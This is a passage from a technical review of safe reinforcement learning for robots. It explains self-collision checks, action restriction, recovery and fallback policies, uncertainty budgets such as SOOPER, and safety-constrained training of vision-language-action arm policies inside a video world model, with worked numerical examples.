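Training with the check recovers part of the lost performance because the network learns to avoid actions that the check would reject. Calculating the reward from the planned motion instead of the measured motion raised the score to 17.60, about 5% below the unprotected policy. In that version the check still replaced 7% of actions, so it has to stay on after training.

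The safety distance was 1 cm, but the links sometimes came closer, to within 0.19 cm on the four-armed robot. The program checked gaps 100 times a second, so it could miss the moment when the links were closest, and the robot did not follow the planned motion exactly. A real robot with looser joints or a less accurate model of its link shapes would need a larger margin. The study's only real robot was a single industrial arm, so the collision rates for two-armed robots come entirely from simulation. After training, the real arm braked correctly when the experimenters turned a monitor into its path.

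The policy is model-free and is trained with proximal policy optimization, a common algorithm. The check contains the model, which engineers wrote instead of fitting to data. Kiemel and Kröger say their method has an advantage over model predictive control because it needs no model of the dynamics. That is true of the policy, but the check depends on a physics simulator, and its torque test needs the mass of each link. The result supports the idea that foresight prevents collisions, but not the claim that the controller has to learn the model.

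The argument for learning without a model is stronger for a robot's surroundings than for its own body. Kiemel (2024), in *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning*, points out that a suitable mathematical model of the surroundings becomes harder to find as robots move into less orderly places.

### Moving obstacles

Stopping is a poor defence against an obstacle moving towards the robot. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Robot Trajectories in the Presence of Moving Obstacles* (Kiemel, Righetti and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaces the braking motion with a second policy, trained beforehand to dodge. Before each action, a background simulation runs that action and then the dodging policy for a fixed number of steps. If a collision occurs in the simulation, the robot takes the dodging policy's action instead.

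They tested this on a simulated arm in three settings: two objects circling the arm on known orbits, balls thrown from random directions, and a person reaching for random points without watching the robot. When the arm took random actions without protection, it collided after about three seconds on average, and in 30% to 38% of cases it hit itself.

With the orbiting objects, the average time before a collision was 2.6 seconds without a check and 2.7 seconds when the check simulated only the current step. Simulating half a second beyond the current step raised the average to 170 seconds, and simulating two seconds beyond it raised the average to more than 2,000 seconds. With the half-second simulation, the arm no longer hit itself or the table, so the remaining collisions were with the moving objects.

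The simulated person was harder to avoid. The arm lasted only 72 seconds on average, even when it looked two seconds further ahead. It lasted more than 2,000 seconds when the experimenters made the person's movements predictable, so the main problem was predicting where the person's hand would go.

The simulation was also too slow to run in real time. On a desktop processor, the half-second check took 1.2 times as long as the motion itself with the orbiting objects, and twice as long with the person. The alternative was a *risk network*, trained on many runs of the dodging policy to estimate the probability of a collision. With this network, the whole controller needed between 9% and 19% of the available time.

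A risk network can learn that a person might reach in several directions, while a single simulation follows only one. But the network can also be wrong about cases that a simulation would get right. With a risk network, policies trained to reach targets went 423 to 1,647 seconds between collisions among the orbiting objects, and 96 to 191 seconds near the person. These figures can't be compared directly with the simulation's, because those came from random actions.

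A stricter risk threshold makes the arm safer but slower. In one comparison near the person, it increased the time between collisions from 96 to 191 seconds but reduced the number of targets the arm reached per second from 0.79 to 0.49.

### Restricting the actions

A controller can also change the set of actions available to the policy, so that it has less need to replace them. One such method is ATACOM, short for "Acting on the TAngent Space of the COnstraint Manifold", which Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*, extended to a wider range of robots. The engineer writes each limit as c(q) ≤ 0, where q is the robot's configuration. The original method adds an extra variable μ to turn the limit into an equation:

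c(q) + ½μ² = 0

Because μ² can't be negative, any combination of q and μ that satisfies the equation also respects the limit. These combinations form a surface, and the policy chooses only directions along it. For a single joint at distance d from its limit, projecting the policy's commanded speed onto the surface multiplies it by

2d / (1 + 2d)

A command of 1 radian per second drops to 0.5 when the joint is 0.5 radians from the limit, to 0.09 at 0.05 radians away, and to zero at the limit. The 2022 version uses a different equation that leaves actions almost unchanged when the joint is far from a limit.

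Liu and colleagues trained a simulated TIAGo++, a wheeled robot with arms, to reach points near a table and inside a shelf under 34 limits, including self-collision and joint range. In another task with a moving person, it averaged 9.2 collisions over two million training steps. The method restricts motion only at the present instant, and small errors remain between one instant and the next. The real robot had no collisions in 25 shelf trials or in 25 trials beside a person. These trials relied on motion capture, and Liu and colleagues say the method needs near-perfect perception and a controller that follows commands closely.

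*X-Safe* (Beaudin, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) needs only a test for whether a given pose causes a collision, whereas ATACOM needs a distance that varies smoothly with the joint angles. X-Safe draws 1,024 random poses within one step of the current one and tests each in a simulator. If too many collide, it cuts away the part of the region where they lie and samples again, up to 12 times. The result is a *polytope*, a region with flat sides. If the polytope does not cover all the movements available in the proposed direction, X-Safe shortens the action but keeps its direction.

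The guarantee limits how much of this region's volume is in collision. With the settings in the experiments, there should be at most a 0.5% chance that more than 2% of the volume is in collision. This would limit the risk of the next action to about 2% if the policy picked points in the region at random, but a policy heading straight for an obstacle doesn't pick them at random. Beaudin and colleagues acknowledge this assumption and add test poses around the intended path to compensate.

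The proof also requires at least 2 ln(1/δ)/(ετ²) samples, where δ is 0.005, ε is 0.02 and τ, a setting of the statistical test, is 0.5. This is about 2,100 samples, twice as many as the experiments used, so the measured results are better evidence than the proof.

A simulated arm picking a can out of a cluttered bin was in collision for 31.3% of time steps without protection and 0.04% with X-Safe, but its success rate fell from 73% to 66%. RAIL, an earlier method with a formal guarantee, allowed collisions in 0.8% of steps and reduced success to 53%. In 25 runs on a real arm, the unprotected policy hit an unfamiliar obstacle every time. With X-Safe it never did, but successful runs took 97 seconds instead of 54.

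When the program cannot confirm that a region is safe, X-Safe falls back to moving the arm towards the region's centre, away from the obstacles. Replacing this fallback with a simple stop reduced success in the simulated task from 66% to 44%, because the arm got stuck near obstacles. Kiemel and Kröger's braking fallback could have the same weakness in a cluttered space.

ATACOM can protect a policy throughout training, while Beaudin and colleagues tested X-Safe only on finished policies trained on demonstrations and on a human operator. X-Safe also checks poses without simulating momentum, so it depends on steps small enough for the arm to stop almost immediately (0.015 radians per joint in the can task).

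### Humanoids and robots with two arms

Some recent robots use a simpler rule, which limits how fast two links may approach each other. *MABEL* (2026), an open design for a mobile robot with two arms, changes the commanded joint speeds as little as possible while satisfying

closing speed ≤ κ(d − d_s)

for every pair of capsules. Here d is the gap, d_s is a safety margin and κ is a constant. With κ at 5 per second and a 2 cm margin, two links 12 cm apart may close at 0.5 metres per second, and links 4 cm apart at 0.1. Following the rule from 12 cm requires braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, so it fails if the motors can't manage that.

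A walking robot may fall if it stops suddenly, and Kiemel proposes braking motions only for robots with a stable base. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots*, place a filter similar to MABEL's between the program that plans joint speeds and the one that calculates torques and keeps the robot balanced. The body never follows the planned speeds exactly, so their theory guarantees only that the robot stays within a slightly enlarged version of the safe set. The enlargement depends on the size of the errors, and they chose cautious settings to allow for it. They report that the filter improved safety margins in simulation and worked in real time on a physical humanoid.

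Some systems also learn to estimate the distances. *A Physics-Informed Collision Learning Framework for Collaborative Robot Motion Generation* (2026) does this for two real arms that share a workspace. When the arms swap places, the planner uses a penalty, not a hard limit, to try to keep them 5 cm apart.

The need for protection is clearest in robots that take written instructions. A *vision-language-action model* turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements, usually without an explicit check for self-collision. In *CoFreeVLA*, Liu, Ou and Zhang (2026) tested six learned policies, most of them vision-language-action models, on a real two-armed robot. The five tasks included pouring beans and handing over a screwdriver. In 54% of trials, the arms hit each other or something they were holding.

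CoFreeVLA adds a network that estimates the risk of self-collision over the next 16 planned actions, or 1.6 seconds. Liu, Ou and Zhang trained it on 200,000 simulated examples labelled by a geometric collision checker, then adjusted it with 350 real runs. When the estimated risk exceeds 0.85, the controller blocks the action and moves the arms apart until the risk falls below 0.30. Collisions fell to 23% of trials, and success rose from 45% to 61%.

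In tests with one of the policies, blocking alone reduced collisions from 62% to 42% of trials. Adding the recovery motion cut them to 34%, and the full system, which also retrains the policy to avoid risky plans, cut them to 25%. The fixed threshold caused false alarms. In one run, the controller interrupted a safe attempt to remove a pen cap, which requires the hands to be close together, and the attempt failed.

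Collisions occurred in almost a quarter of trials, compared with none for Kiemel and Kröger, but they are much harder to prevent in these tasks, which require close contact on a real robot and involve held objects whose position in the grip is uncertain. For the arms alone, a learned estimate seems an unnecessary source of error when a program can calculate the distances. Kiemel and Kröger's collision check and policy together took at most 2.4 seconds of computing for eight seconds of motion on ARMAR-6. A learned estimate is more useful for the objects in the hands.

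### Objects missing from the model

None of the geometric checks can detect a collision with something that isn't in the model. Suppose one hand in the earlier example holds a rod that sticks out 12 cm towards the other. The braking motion that passed the check ends with the hands 11 cm apart, so the rod hits the other hand. A heavy load can reduce the gap even if it doesn't stick out. If it lowers the available braking from 5 to 4 radians per second squared, the arms stop only 6 cm apart.

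Adding the object to the model solves this if the robot knows the object's shape and how it sits in the grip. For their real-world runs, Liu, Ou and Zhang used measured models of the objects and also labelled collisions from contact events and jumps in motor torque. *Collision-Aware Humanoid Whole-Body Control under Imperfect Tracking Targets* (Gadde, Mailk and colleagues, 2026) instead represents the robot, held objects and surroundings as clouds of points. A learned layer uses these to trade off following commands against avoiding collisions, so a collision is still possible. In simulation, it avoided collisions better than other designs, including when the robot carried an object. The paper also demonstrates it on a real humanoid.

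Soft parts are harder because joint angles don't determine their shape. A hose along the forearm can bulge outwards when the elbow bends, and a towel in the hand can swing into the other arm. An engineer can enclose a hose in a thicker capsule, but the arms must then stay further apart all the time. A capsule around a towel might have to be so large that the robot could no longer fold the towel.

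The geometric check will miss some collisions, so it also helps to make them less harmful. MABEL's arms and torso are controlled softly enough to give way when pushed, which can reduce the damage.

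## Learning on a real robot: slow crashes and fallback policies

A robot's controller can get the shape of its own arm from design files, but it has no such file for a building the robot has never entered. The robot has to learn about the building while operating in it, and its model is least accurate at the start. Engineers handle this early period mainly by making the first accidents harmless, or by giving the robot a second policy that takes over before an accident happens.

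### Slow crashes

Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, taught a drone and a model car to avoid obstacles using camera images. Their learned model is narrower than most. The engineers supplied approximate rules of motion, and a neural network learned only the part that depends on the surroundings, namely the probability that a planned sequence of commands ends in a collision. At each step, the planner compares a fixed list of paths at different speeds (190 for the drone, 49 for the car), carries out the first command of the cheapest path, and then compares them all again. The cost of a path is

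C_task + P̃ · λ_coll · v²

C_task measures how far the vehicle is from its target speed, v is its actual speed, and λ_coll is a weight. Halving the speed cuts the charge for a crash to a quarter, which is also what it does to the energy of the impact. P̃ is a deliberately gloomy estimate of the probability of a collision:

P̃ = L( mean(f) + λ_std · std(f) ), where L(y) = 1/(1 + e^−y)

Here f is the network's raw score, which L converts to a probability. To estimate how reliable the score is, the program trains several networks, each on a different random resample of the data, and runs each one repeatedly with a few random units switched off. The more the resulting scores differ, the larger their standard deviation, which raises P̃. Kahn and colleagues measure this spread on the raw scores because L would hide it. Scores of −10 and −5 are far apart, but both convert to a probability below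 1%.

In an invented example, the average score is −3 in both a familiar corridor and an unfamiliar one, which on its own means a 5% collision risk. The spread is 0.5 in the familiar corridor and 3 in the unfamiliar one, so with λ_std at 1, P̃ is 8% in the first and 50% in the second. If the task cost equals the shortfall from a target of 1.2 metres per second, and λ_coll is 5, the speed with the lowest total cost is the full 1.2 in the familiar corridor and 0.2 in the unfamiliar one. A crash at 0.2 metres per second does little damage, and it gives the networks an example of a situation where their predictions were uncertain.

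In simulation, a drone had to fly past a pillar at 0.5 metres per second. When the planner did not account for uncertainty, the drone nearly reached this speed by the end but had fast collisions along the way. With uncertainty included, the collisions were slower. With a large λ_std, the drone took longer to learn and never reached its target speed.

A drone might crash less simply because it flies cautiously everywhere. Kahn and colleagues checked this by replacing the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 did not improve safety. A constant of 100 did, but the drone then performed its task much worse. Raising λ_coll without considering uncertainty didn't help either. So it seems to matter where the drone is cautious.

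The results on real vehicles are similar but more limited. The drone started with six flights by a human pilot, two of which ended in crashes, and then practised flying around one obstacle at up to 1.6 metres per second. With uncertainty included, it had fewer collisions, especially fast ones, but ended up flying more slowly. A pilot prevented some of the damage by taking over whenever a crash was imminent, and the algorithm recorded each takeover as a collision. Nobody intervened for the car, so it could hit things at full speed. In two runs of about 15 minutes each, the version with uncertainty had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 metres per second than the version without it. By the end, both versions avoided collisions in almost 70% of drives. A 13% difference over two runs is weak evidence, and the simulated comparison with a constant is more convincing.

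The method also requires slow accidents to be mild. They are mild for a small car but not for a walking robot, which falls about as far when walking slowly as when walking fast.

### A second policy

*Recovery RL*, one of the methods that Thomas and colleagues compared with SMBPO, splits the work between a task policy that only pursues reward and a recovery policy that only reduces risk. In that paper, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) decide between the two with a *safety critic*, a network that estimates the discounted probability of a future violation:

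Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ]

The cost c is 1 if the state is a violation and 0 otherwise. If the task policy proposes an action whose Q_risk is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. Because of the discount, the threshold also determines how early the recovery policy steps in. For example, with made-up values of 0.8 for γ_risk and 0.3 for the threshold, a crash that is certain to happen in five steps scores 0.33 and triggers the recovery policy, but one six steps away scores 0.26 and does not.

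The critic needs examples of accidents before training begins. The robot still has these accidents, but people choose when and how they happen. In the navigation tasks, Thananjeyan and colleagues collected examples by steering the robot at the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a simulated arm lifts one block without toppling the others, they recorded 20,000 steps, though 1,000 were enough.

When the recovery policy overrules the task policy, the program records the action the task policy proposed, together with what actually followed. For example, if the task policy proposes pushing towards an obstacle and the recovery policy backs away, the program records the push, so the task policy learns that pushing there makes no progress. If the program recorded "backed away" instead, the task policy would learn nothing about the push and might keep proposing it. Without this relabelling, the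 simulated arm rarely succeeded.

Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by the ratio of successes to violations. In six simulated tasks, Recovery RL scored 2 to 20 times higher than the next best method. It scored three times higher on a real surgical research robot, which had to bring its tip within 2 millimetres of a target without touching printed obstacles. The ratio can improve just because the robot succeeds more often, so it is only a rough measure of safety.

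In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when violations occurred. The critic had detected the danger, but the recovery policy took over too late or failed to prevent the violation. In the two block-lifting tasks, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model did much better than one trained without a model. Thananjeyan and colleagues suspect that planning makes up for some of the critic's errors.

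### Training wheels for a walking robot

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues at Google (2022) used a learning policy and a recovery policy to train a four-legged robot weighing 12.7 kilograms. They wrote down the warning signs themselves because they didn't trust a learned critic to recognise danger. The recovery policy takes over if the robot's body tilts more than 15 degrees, if its height falls below 20 centimetres or rises above 30, or if it moves or rolls sideways too fast.

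The program uses an approximate model of the robot's dynamics, written by engineers, to help decide when the recovery policy should return control to the learning policy. It simulates what would happen if the learning policy resumed, and waits if any predicted state shows a warning sign. The table gives results for a simulated robot learning to walk with its feet close together, as on a catwalk. The last row shows Recovery RL on the same task.

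| Look-ahead | Falls | Uses of the recovery policy | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 551 | 106,280 | 1,517 |
| 0.08 s | 548 | 104,532 | 1,677 |
| 0.16 s | 335 | 116,155 | 1,575 |
| 0.24 s | 299 | 157,285 | 1,506 |
| 0.32 s | 204 | 194,198 | 1,433 |
| Recovery RL | 603 | 485,633 | 894 |

Looking a third of a second ahead prevented more than half of the falls and reduced the reward only slightly. Yang and colleagues also tried lowering the threshold for warning signs, with the look-ahead fixed at 0.16 seconds. The lowest threshold reduced falls only to 275 and cut the reward to 677. In simulation, then, looking further ahead improved safety with less loss of reward than lowering the threshold did.

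The look-ahead took too much computing to use on the real robot, so Yang and colleagues switched it off and ran the recovery policy for one second each time. The robot practised an energy-saving walk for 45 minutes and the catwalk for 29 minutes without falling. It learned to walk with 34% less energy and to place its feet 41% closer together. It also practised balancing on two legs for 28 minutes, starting from a policy trained in simulation, and fell four times.

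So fixed thresholds and a timer determined when to switch in the hardware tests. A lower-level controller still relied on prediction, using the engineers' model to calculate motor torques 250 times a second, but none of this model was learned from the robot's own experience. The recovery policy on the real robot was also a conventional controller tuned in simulation, because it worked better there than a learned network.

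In *Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World*, a blog post about the work, Yang (2022) compares the recovery policy to training wheels. A small penalty for each use encourages the learning policy to manage without it. In the energy-saving walk, the recovery policy's share of the steps fell from 20% to almost nothing. In two-legged balancing, its share fell only from 82.5% to 67.5%, so the robot still depended on the recovery policy most of the time.

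Most of the safety came from work done before learning started. Yang and colleagues adjusted the warning thresholds on the real robot while it acted at random, until the recovery policy could keep it upright. The robot probably fell a few times during this tuning. The tuning also relied on engineers' good understanding of how four-legged robots fall over. For a machine whose failures are less well understood, someone would have to find the thresholds by experiment.

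### SOOPER: a budget for the fallback

SOOPER (Safe Online Optimism for Pessimistic Expansion in RL), an algorithm by Wendl and colleagues, replaces fixed thresholds with a running estimate of expected harm. It computes this estimate with a learned model, which it refits after each episode. The algorithm solves a constrained Markov decision process with safety budget d, and starts with a fallback policy that already meets the budget.

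For every state and action, the model gives a central prediction μ of the next state and an uncertainty σ. Any other model f counts as plausible if it stays close enough to the central one everywhere:

|f(s, a) − μ(s, a)| ≤ β σ(s, a)

The factor β sets the margin's width. A plausible model has to satisfy this condition for every episode so far, so new data can only remove models from the set. As in the theory behind SMBPO, the model is calibrated if the true dynamics are in the set.

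Ideally, the controller would find the plausible model in which the fallback does worst, and use the cost under that model. Searching the whole set is impractical, so SOOPER follows the central prediction and adds a charge for uncertainty at each step:

Q_c(s, a) = E[ Σ γᵗ ( c(s_t, a_t) + λ‖σ(s_t, a_t)‖ ) ]

This is the estimated cost of taking action a now and following the *fallback* from then on. Wendl and colleagues prove that, with a large enough λ, the fallback's true expected cost is no higher than this estimate. At step t, the learning policy may act only if

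cost so far + γᵗ Q_c(s_t, a_t) < d

Otherwise, the fallback acts.

Suppose a small car has to reach a goal behind some tyres. All the numbers in this example are invented. Each step in contact with a tyre costs 1, the budget is 3, and the discount factor is 0.99. By step 20, the car has used up 1.0 of the budget, and the learning policy proposes cutting between two tyres. If the car does this and then follows the fallback, the model predicts a further contact cost of 0.9. The discounted uncertainties along the way add up to 0.12, and λ is 20, so the charge for uncertainty is 2.4 and Q_c is 3.3. The total is

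1.0 + 0.82 × 3.3 = 3.7

This is over budget, so the fallback policy drives the car round the tyres. After more drives in that area, the uncertainties add up to only 0.05. The uncertainty charge drops to 1.0 and the total to 2.6, so the car is allowed through the gap. The total fell only because the predictions became less uncertain, since the predicted contact cost is the same as before.

The rule always keeps a cautious fallback available, like Kiemel and Kröger's braking motion. Wendl and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions and with a chosen high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every training episode.

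The budget limits only an average, however. A car that has touched nothing so far has its whole budget left, so the rule allows it to take an action with an expected cost of 2.9. Setting the budget to zero wouldn't produce a perfectly safe learner either. The total can't be less than zero, so the learning policy would never act and the robot would always follow its fallback.

### Ending the imagined drive

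Inside the model, the policy can try any action. An imagined drive ends when the check fails, and the policy then receives a final reward, which is a cautious estimate of what the fallback policy would have earned from there.

Suppose that from the car's present position the fallback would earn a reward of 40, the direct line between the tyres would earn 70, and a slightly wider line would earn 55 (these numbers are also invented). If the direct line fails the check immediately, the policy gets 40 for attempting it. The wider line passes, so the policy gets 55 and learns to choose it. If no permitted line earned more than 40, the policy would do best to let the fallback take over, and it would learn this too from the final reward. A policy trained this way learns to avoid the fallback wherever it can do better alone, without a separate penalty for using it.

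Because the imagined problem no longer contains a budget, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can solve it without a Lagrange multiplier. Wendl and colleagues say that earlier work, including that of Thomas and colleagues, treats the final reward as a setting to tune. This is a little unfair to SMBPO, which has a formula for that reward, but the formula requires a horizon that nobody knows in advance.

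A policy trained only to maximise task reward might never visit the states where more data would show that a better route is safe. SOOPER therefore also rewards the policy for visiting uncertain states. The safety check still counts uncertainty against an action, so the car tends to explore as far as the check allows. Wendl and colleagues prove that the total reward lost during learning, compared with the best safe policy, grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks towards zero.

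### From simulation to a race car

The working program resembles MBPO. It uses an ensemble of neural networks as its model and estimates uncertainty from how much the networks disagree. It also learns the reward and the safety cost from data.

Wendl and colleagues first tested it on five simulated tasks. They trained a cautious policy with altered physics, to represent an inaccurate simulator, and then continued training with the true physics. The comparison included SAILR, which also has a backup policy and ends a trajectory when the backup takes over, and two standard methods for constrained problems, CRPO and Primal-Dual, which don't guarantee safety during training. All the methods started from the same policies, with five random seeds per task.

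SOOPER stayed within the budget throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, no other method that stayed within the budget earned clearly more reward. The experimenters generally estimated cost by averaging over 128 trajectories, so these results give little information about the worst single run. SOOPER also stayed within the budget when it learned to swing up a pendulum from camera images, and when its fallback policy came from two million recorded steps of a navigation task instead of a simulator.

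The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received commands 60 times a second. The car had to reach a goal behind three tyres, and its fallback policy came from a physics-based simulator. In five separate runs, it stayed within its safety budget throughout and ended with about twice the fallback's reward. This is better evidence for learning on real machines than Kahn and colleagues had, because the car started with a usable policy, improved on it substantially and had to meet a stated limit. But the test used only one small car on one course, and the main comparison was with the car's own starting policy.

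### Conditions of the proof

The proof requires a fallback that meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start. It also assumes that, from *every* state, the fallback has no higher expected cost than the best policy the budget allows. This is a demanding condition because the learning policy takes the robot to places the fallback would avoid. A fallback that drives slowly around the tyres may never have had to steer a car away from one at full speed. The penalty for uncertainty should make the switch happen earlier in such states, but the theorem still assumes that the fallback can handle them.

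Calibration is no easier to establish for SOOPER than it was for SMBPO, because SOOPER also relies on networks that may all make the same mistake. Wendl and colleagues report that the disagreement between the networks was reliable in practice. Kahn and colleagues warned that overly optimistic uncertainty estimates could lead to catastrophic failures, and that warning also applies to SOOPER.

The proof also assumes known limits on how complicated the dynamics are and on how quickly the outcome can change with the state and action. Collisions fit these assumptions badly, because a car that clips a tyre may spin, while one that passes a millimetre away carries on. A cost function that jumps from 0 to 1 on contact violates any limit on the rate of change. An engineer could make the cost rise gradually near the tyre, but the limit would still have to be very large to allow for a sharp impact.

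These constants affect how the controller behaves. In the theorem, with costs between 0 and 1 and a suitably scaled model, the weight on uncertainty is

λ = γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) β / σ_noise

where n is the number of values in the state and σ_noise is the size of the random disturbances. With γ at 0.99, nine values in the state, β at 3 and σ_noise at 0.1 (the last three invented), λ is almost 12,000. An uncertainty of one thousandth would then add about 12 to the cost of a single step, while a collision adds at most 1. A controller with this weight would hardly ever let the learning policy act, so a useful one almost certainly needs a smaller λ than the proof requires. The theorem explains why the design makes sense, but the evidence that the race car was safe comes from driving it.

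### One limit for many models

In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, which comes largely from the same group at ETH Zurich, Vignola and colleagues argue that penalizing uncertainty, as SOOPER does, makes a controller too cautious. Their algorithm instead requires the policy to stay within the safety budget in every sampled model. Suppose the road's grip is unknown. One sampled model might have low grip all the way round and another high grip, and the policy has to stay within the budget in both. SOOPER's penalty builds up at every uncertain step, even when all the uncertainty comes from the same unknown grip.

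The safety proof requires at least one sampled model to be close to the truth, and the number of samples needed grows very quickly with the size of the state. Suppose the prior model is off by a moderate amount (B = 1 and φ = 1 in the paper's notation), and the chance of having no close sample must be at most 1%. The formula then requires about 410 models for a state with three values and about 15 million for a state with ten. The race car's observations contained 45 values, and the experimenters used an ensemble of neural networks instead, so the hardware result doesn't follow from the theorem, as with SOOPER. They say that far fewer samples than the formula requires are enough in practice.

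SOOPER checks every action during an episode and can switch to its fallback partway through, whereas Vignola and colleagues' algorithm chooses a policy before the episode starts and runs it to the end. This avoids the run-time check, but no second policy takes over if the car meets something that none of the sampled models predicted. The ability to switch seems worth having on a machine that could injure someone.

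Vignola and colleagues encourage exploration by requiring the policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty in each episode, instead of adding a bonus to the reward. The requirement changes nothing if the most rewarding policy already meets it. If no safe policy can meet it, the algorithm has learned enough and stops. On a simulated pendulum, this approach found a good policy faster than an earlier method that spent its first three or five episodes only exploring.

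The two groups' race-car tests can't show which method is better, because SOOPER's main test started from a simulator and the other group's test started from recorded drives. Both methods also rely on someone returning the car to the start after each episode, and both papers leave learning without such resets to future work. Google's robot walked back to its starting position by itself, which matters if a robot is to practise for hours unsupervised.

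### Dodging without a forecast

Kohlbrenner, Pudasaini and colleagues (2026) trained simulated humanoids to dodge balls using 64 distance sensors spread over the body. Their paper's title, *Move, Don't Think*, suggests that a robot might avoid collisions better without predicting them. The balls started two to three metres away and travelled at four to six metres per second, so the robot had well under a second to move. Some policies received only current information, while others also received a forecast of whether, when and where a ball would hit. The table shows how many rounds of training the policies needed to dodge successfully in 25% of attempts.

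| Current information | Without forecast | With forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Exact position of the ball | 427 | 770 |
| Nearest distance at each sensor | 1,026 | 2,024 |
| Compressed sensor readings | 2,082 | 2,663 |

The forecast slowed learning in every case, even when it gave the ball's true future position. Kohlbrenner and colleagues attribute this mainly to the extra inputs, which a small network has to learn to use. Each policy had two layers of 32 units and limited training. Only one ball approached at a time, so its current position already gave the robot most of the information it needed.

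This is reasonable evidence that a policy can dodge a nearby object without a forecast among its inputs. It isn't evidence against using forecasts as SMBPO or SOOPER does, because Kohlbrenner and colleagues tested neither use. SMBPO uses its model only during training, so its finished policy also acts without a forecast. SOOPER uses predictions to decide whether an action may go ahead.

Their robots also learned by falling over and being hit by balls. Even the fastest learner, which knew the ball's exact position, needed 338 rounds to reach a 10% success rate. Those rounds took more than 100 hours of robot time and included over 100,000 failed attempts, each ending in a fall or a hit.

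## A robot arm trained inside a video model

The humanoids that dodged balls had sensors that measured distances, and a robot arm can calculate the gaps between its links from its joint angles. Many newer robots rely mainly on cameras. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 numbers, and none of them is the distance from the hand to a cup. Before an engineer can write a test for whether the hand is touching the cup, a program has to find both in the image, even when one partly hides the other.

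Some accidents would be hard to define even with perfect measurements. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a robot picking up an open bag of sweets. A formula for spilling would have to account for how the soft bag folds and how the sweets slide inside it, where the camera can't see them. But anyone watching can tell when sweets have landed on the table. Researchers therefore have a person or a simulator label examples as safe or unsafe, and train a network to reproduce the labels. The network replaces the list of unsafe states that an engineer had to supply for SMBPO, but it can mislabel situations unlike its examples.

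This problem is acute for robots that run on vision-language-action models, because they are meant to handle many objects and instructions. One such model, OpenVLA-OFT, is a neural network with seven billion parameters. It receives an image and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs seven numbers for each control step, six to move and turn the hand and one for the gripper. These models learn mainly by copying demonstrations, so a model trained only on careful ones has no examples of what leads to a collision.

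In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) had already trained controllers from camera images with a separate safety cost. Their world model compresses each image into a shorter code and predicts how the code, the reward and the cost will change. In one version, the policy is trained on imagined rollouts of 15 steps, and a Lagrange multiplier (an adjustable weight on the safety cost) balances cost against reward. On five simulated navigation tasks, this version's cost was 94.3% lower than that of LAMBDA, an earlier world-model method, at a similar reward. During training, the simulator supplied the true cost of each step, which a camera on a real robot can't do.

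### Eight steps at a time

*SafeDojo* (2026), from researchers at Peking University and other institutions, describes a way to train a vision-language-action model inside a video model. The video model is an adapted version of Wan 2.2, a general video generator, and has 14 billion parameters. Given a few recent frames and a series of arm movements, it generates the frames that should follow. A rollout goes like this:

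1. The policy looks at the current image and the instruction, and proposes its next eight control steps.
2. A small network, the contact predictor, takes the video model's compressed version of the current scene and the eight proposed actions. It outputs the probability of touching an obstacle at each step.
3. The video model generates eight new frames, one per step.
4. Another network scores each new frame for whether the task has succeeded.
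5. The process repeats from the generated frames.

A rollout can last 240 steps on most tasks, which takes 30 consecutive predictions, and 512 steps on the longest ones, which takes 64. After the start, the video model predicts from frames it generated itself, so its errors compound. To make it more robust to bad input, the developers froze the input frames in 5% of training cases.

The program averages the success scores over the whole rollout, but for safety it averages only the 16 highest contact probabilities. Suppose the predicted probability of contact is 0.9 at eight steps and 0.02 at the other 232. The average over all 240 steps is 0.05, which looks harmless, while the average of the top 16 is 0.46.

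### One update of the multiplier

From the same image and instruction, the program generates a group of 16 rollouts. It measures how far each rollout's success score and cost lie above or below the group's average, in standard deviations, and combines the two:

A = A_success − ηA_cost

Training makes the actions in rollouts with a positive A more likely and the others less likely. The multiplier η then changes according to the group's average cost, with a budget of 0.2 and a rate of 0.05:

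η ← max( 0, η + 0.05 × (average cost − 0.2) )

In the main experiments, η starts at 0.2. Suppose ten of the 16 rollouts have a cost of 0.1 and six have a cost of 0.9. The average is 0.4, which is 0.2 over budget, so η rises by 0.01 to 0.21. If the average cost later drops to 0.1, η falls by 0.005 per update.

The average cost lies between 0 and 1, so one update can raise η by at most 0.04 or lower it by at most 0.01. Training lasts only 20 to 100 updates, so the starting value matters a great deal. On one task, the share of episodes that succeeded without a collision was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2, 48% with 0.3 and 26% with 0.6. Engineers therefore still had to tune the starting value, even though the multiplier is meant to save them from guessing a penalty weight. Keeping η fixed at 0.3 gave 46%, almost as good as adapting it from there.

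A multiplier of 0.2 also makes the penalty mild. In a group of 16, a rollout's cost can be at most 3.9 standard deviations above the average, so the deduction is at most 0.78. If a rollout's success score is one standard deviation above average, A stays positive however much contact the network predicts, and training reinforces the collision along with the success. The method may still work because collisions often spoil the task, so the success score already discourages many of them. *SafeDojo* reports that they can block the arm, loosen its grip or knock the target object away.

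The budget is also not a collision rate, because even a certain collision can fall within it. If a collision is certain for three of the 16 steps and the predicted risk is zero at the others, the average predicted risk is 3/16, or 0.19, which is within the budget. A hard knock can last less than three steps.

### Simulated tasks with an obstacle

The developers tested SafeDojo on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark in which a simulated arm must move household objects without touching an obstacle. The benchmark has four suites of four tasks each. Three suites vary the object's starting position, its destination or the object itself, and the fourth requires two placements in a row. The obstacle stands either near the target object or farther away, in the arm's path. Training used only obstacles near the target, so the obstacles in the arm's path tested whether the policies worked in a new layout.

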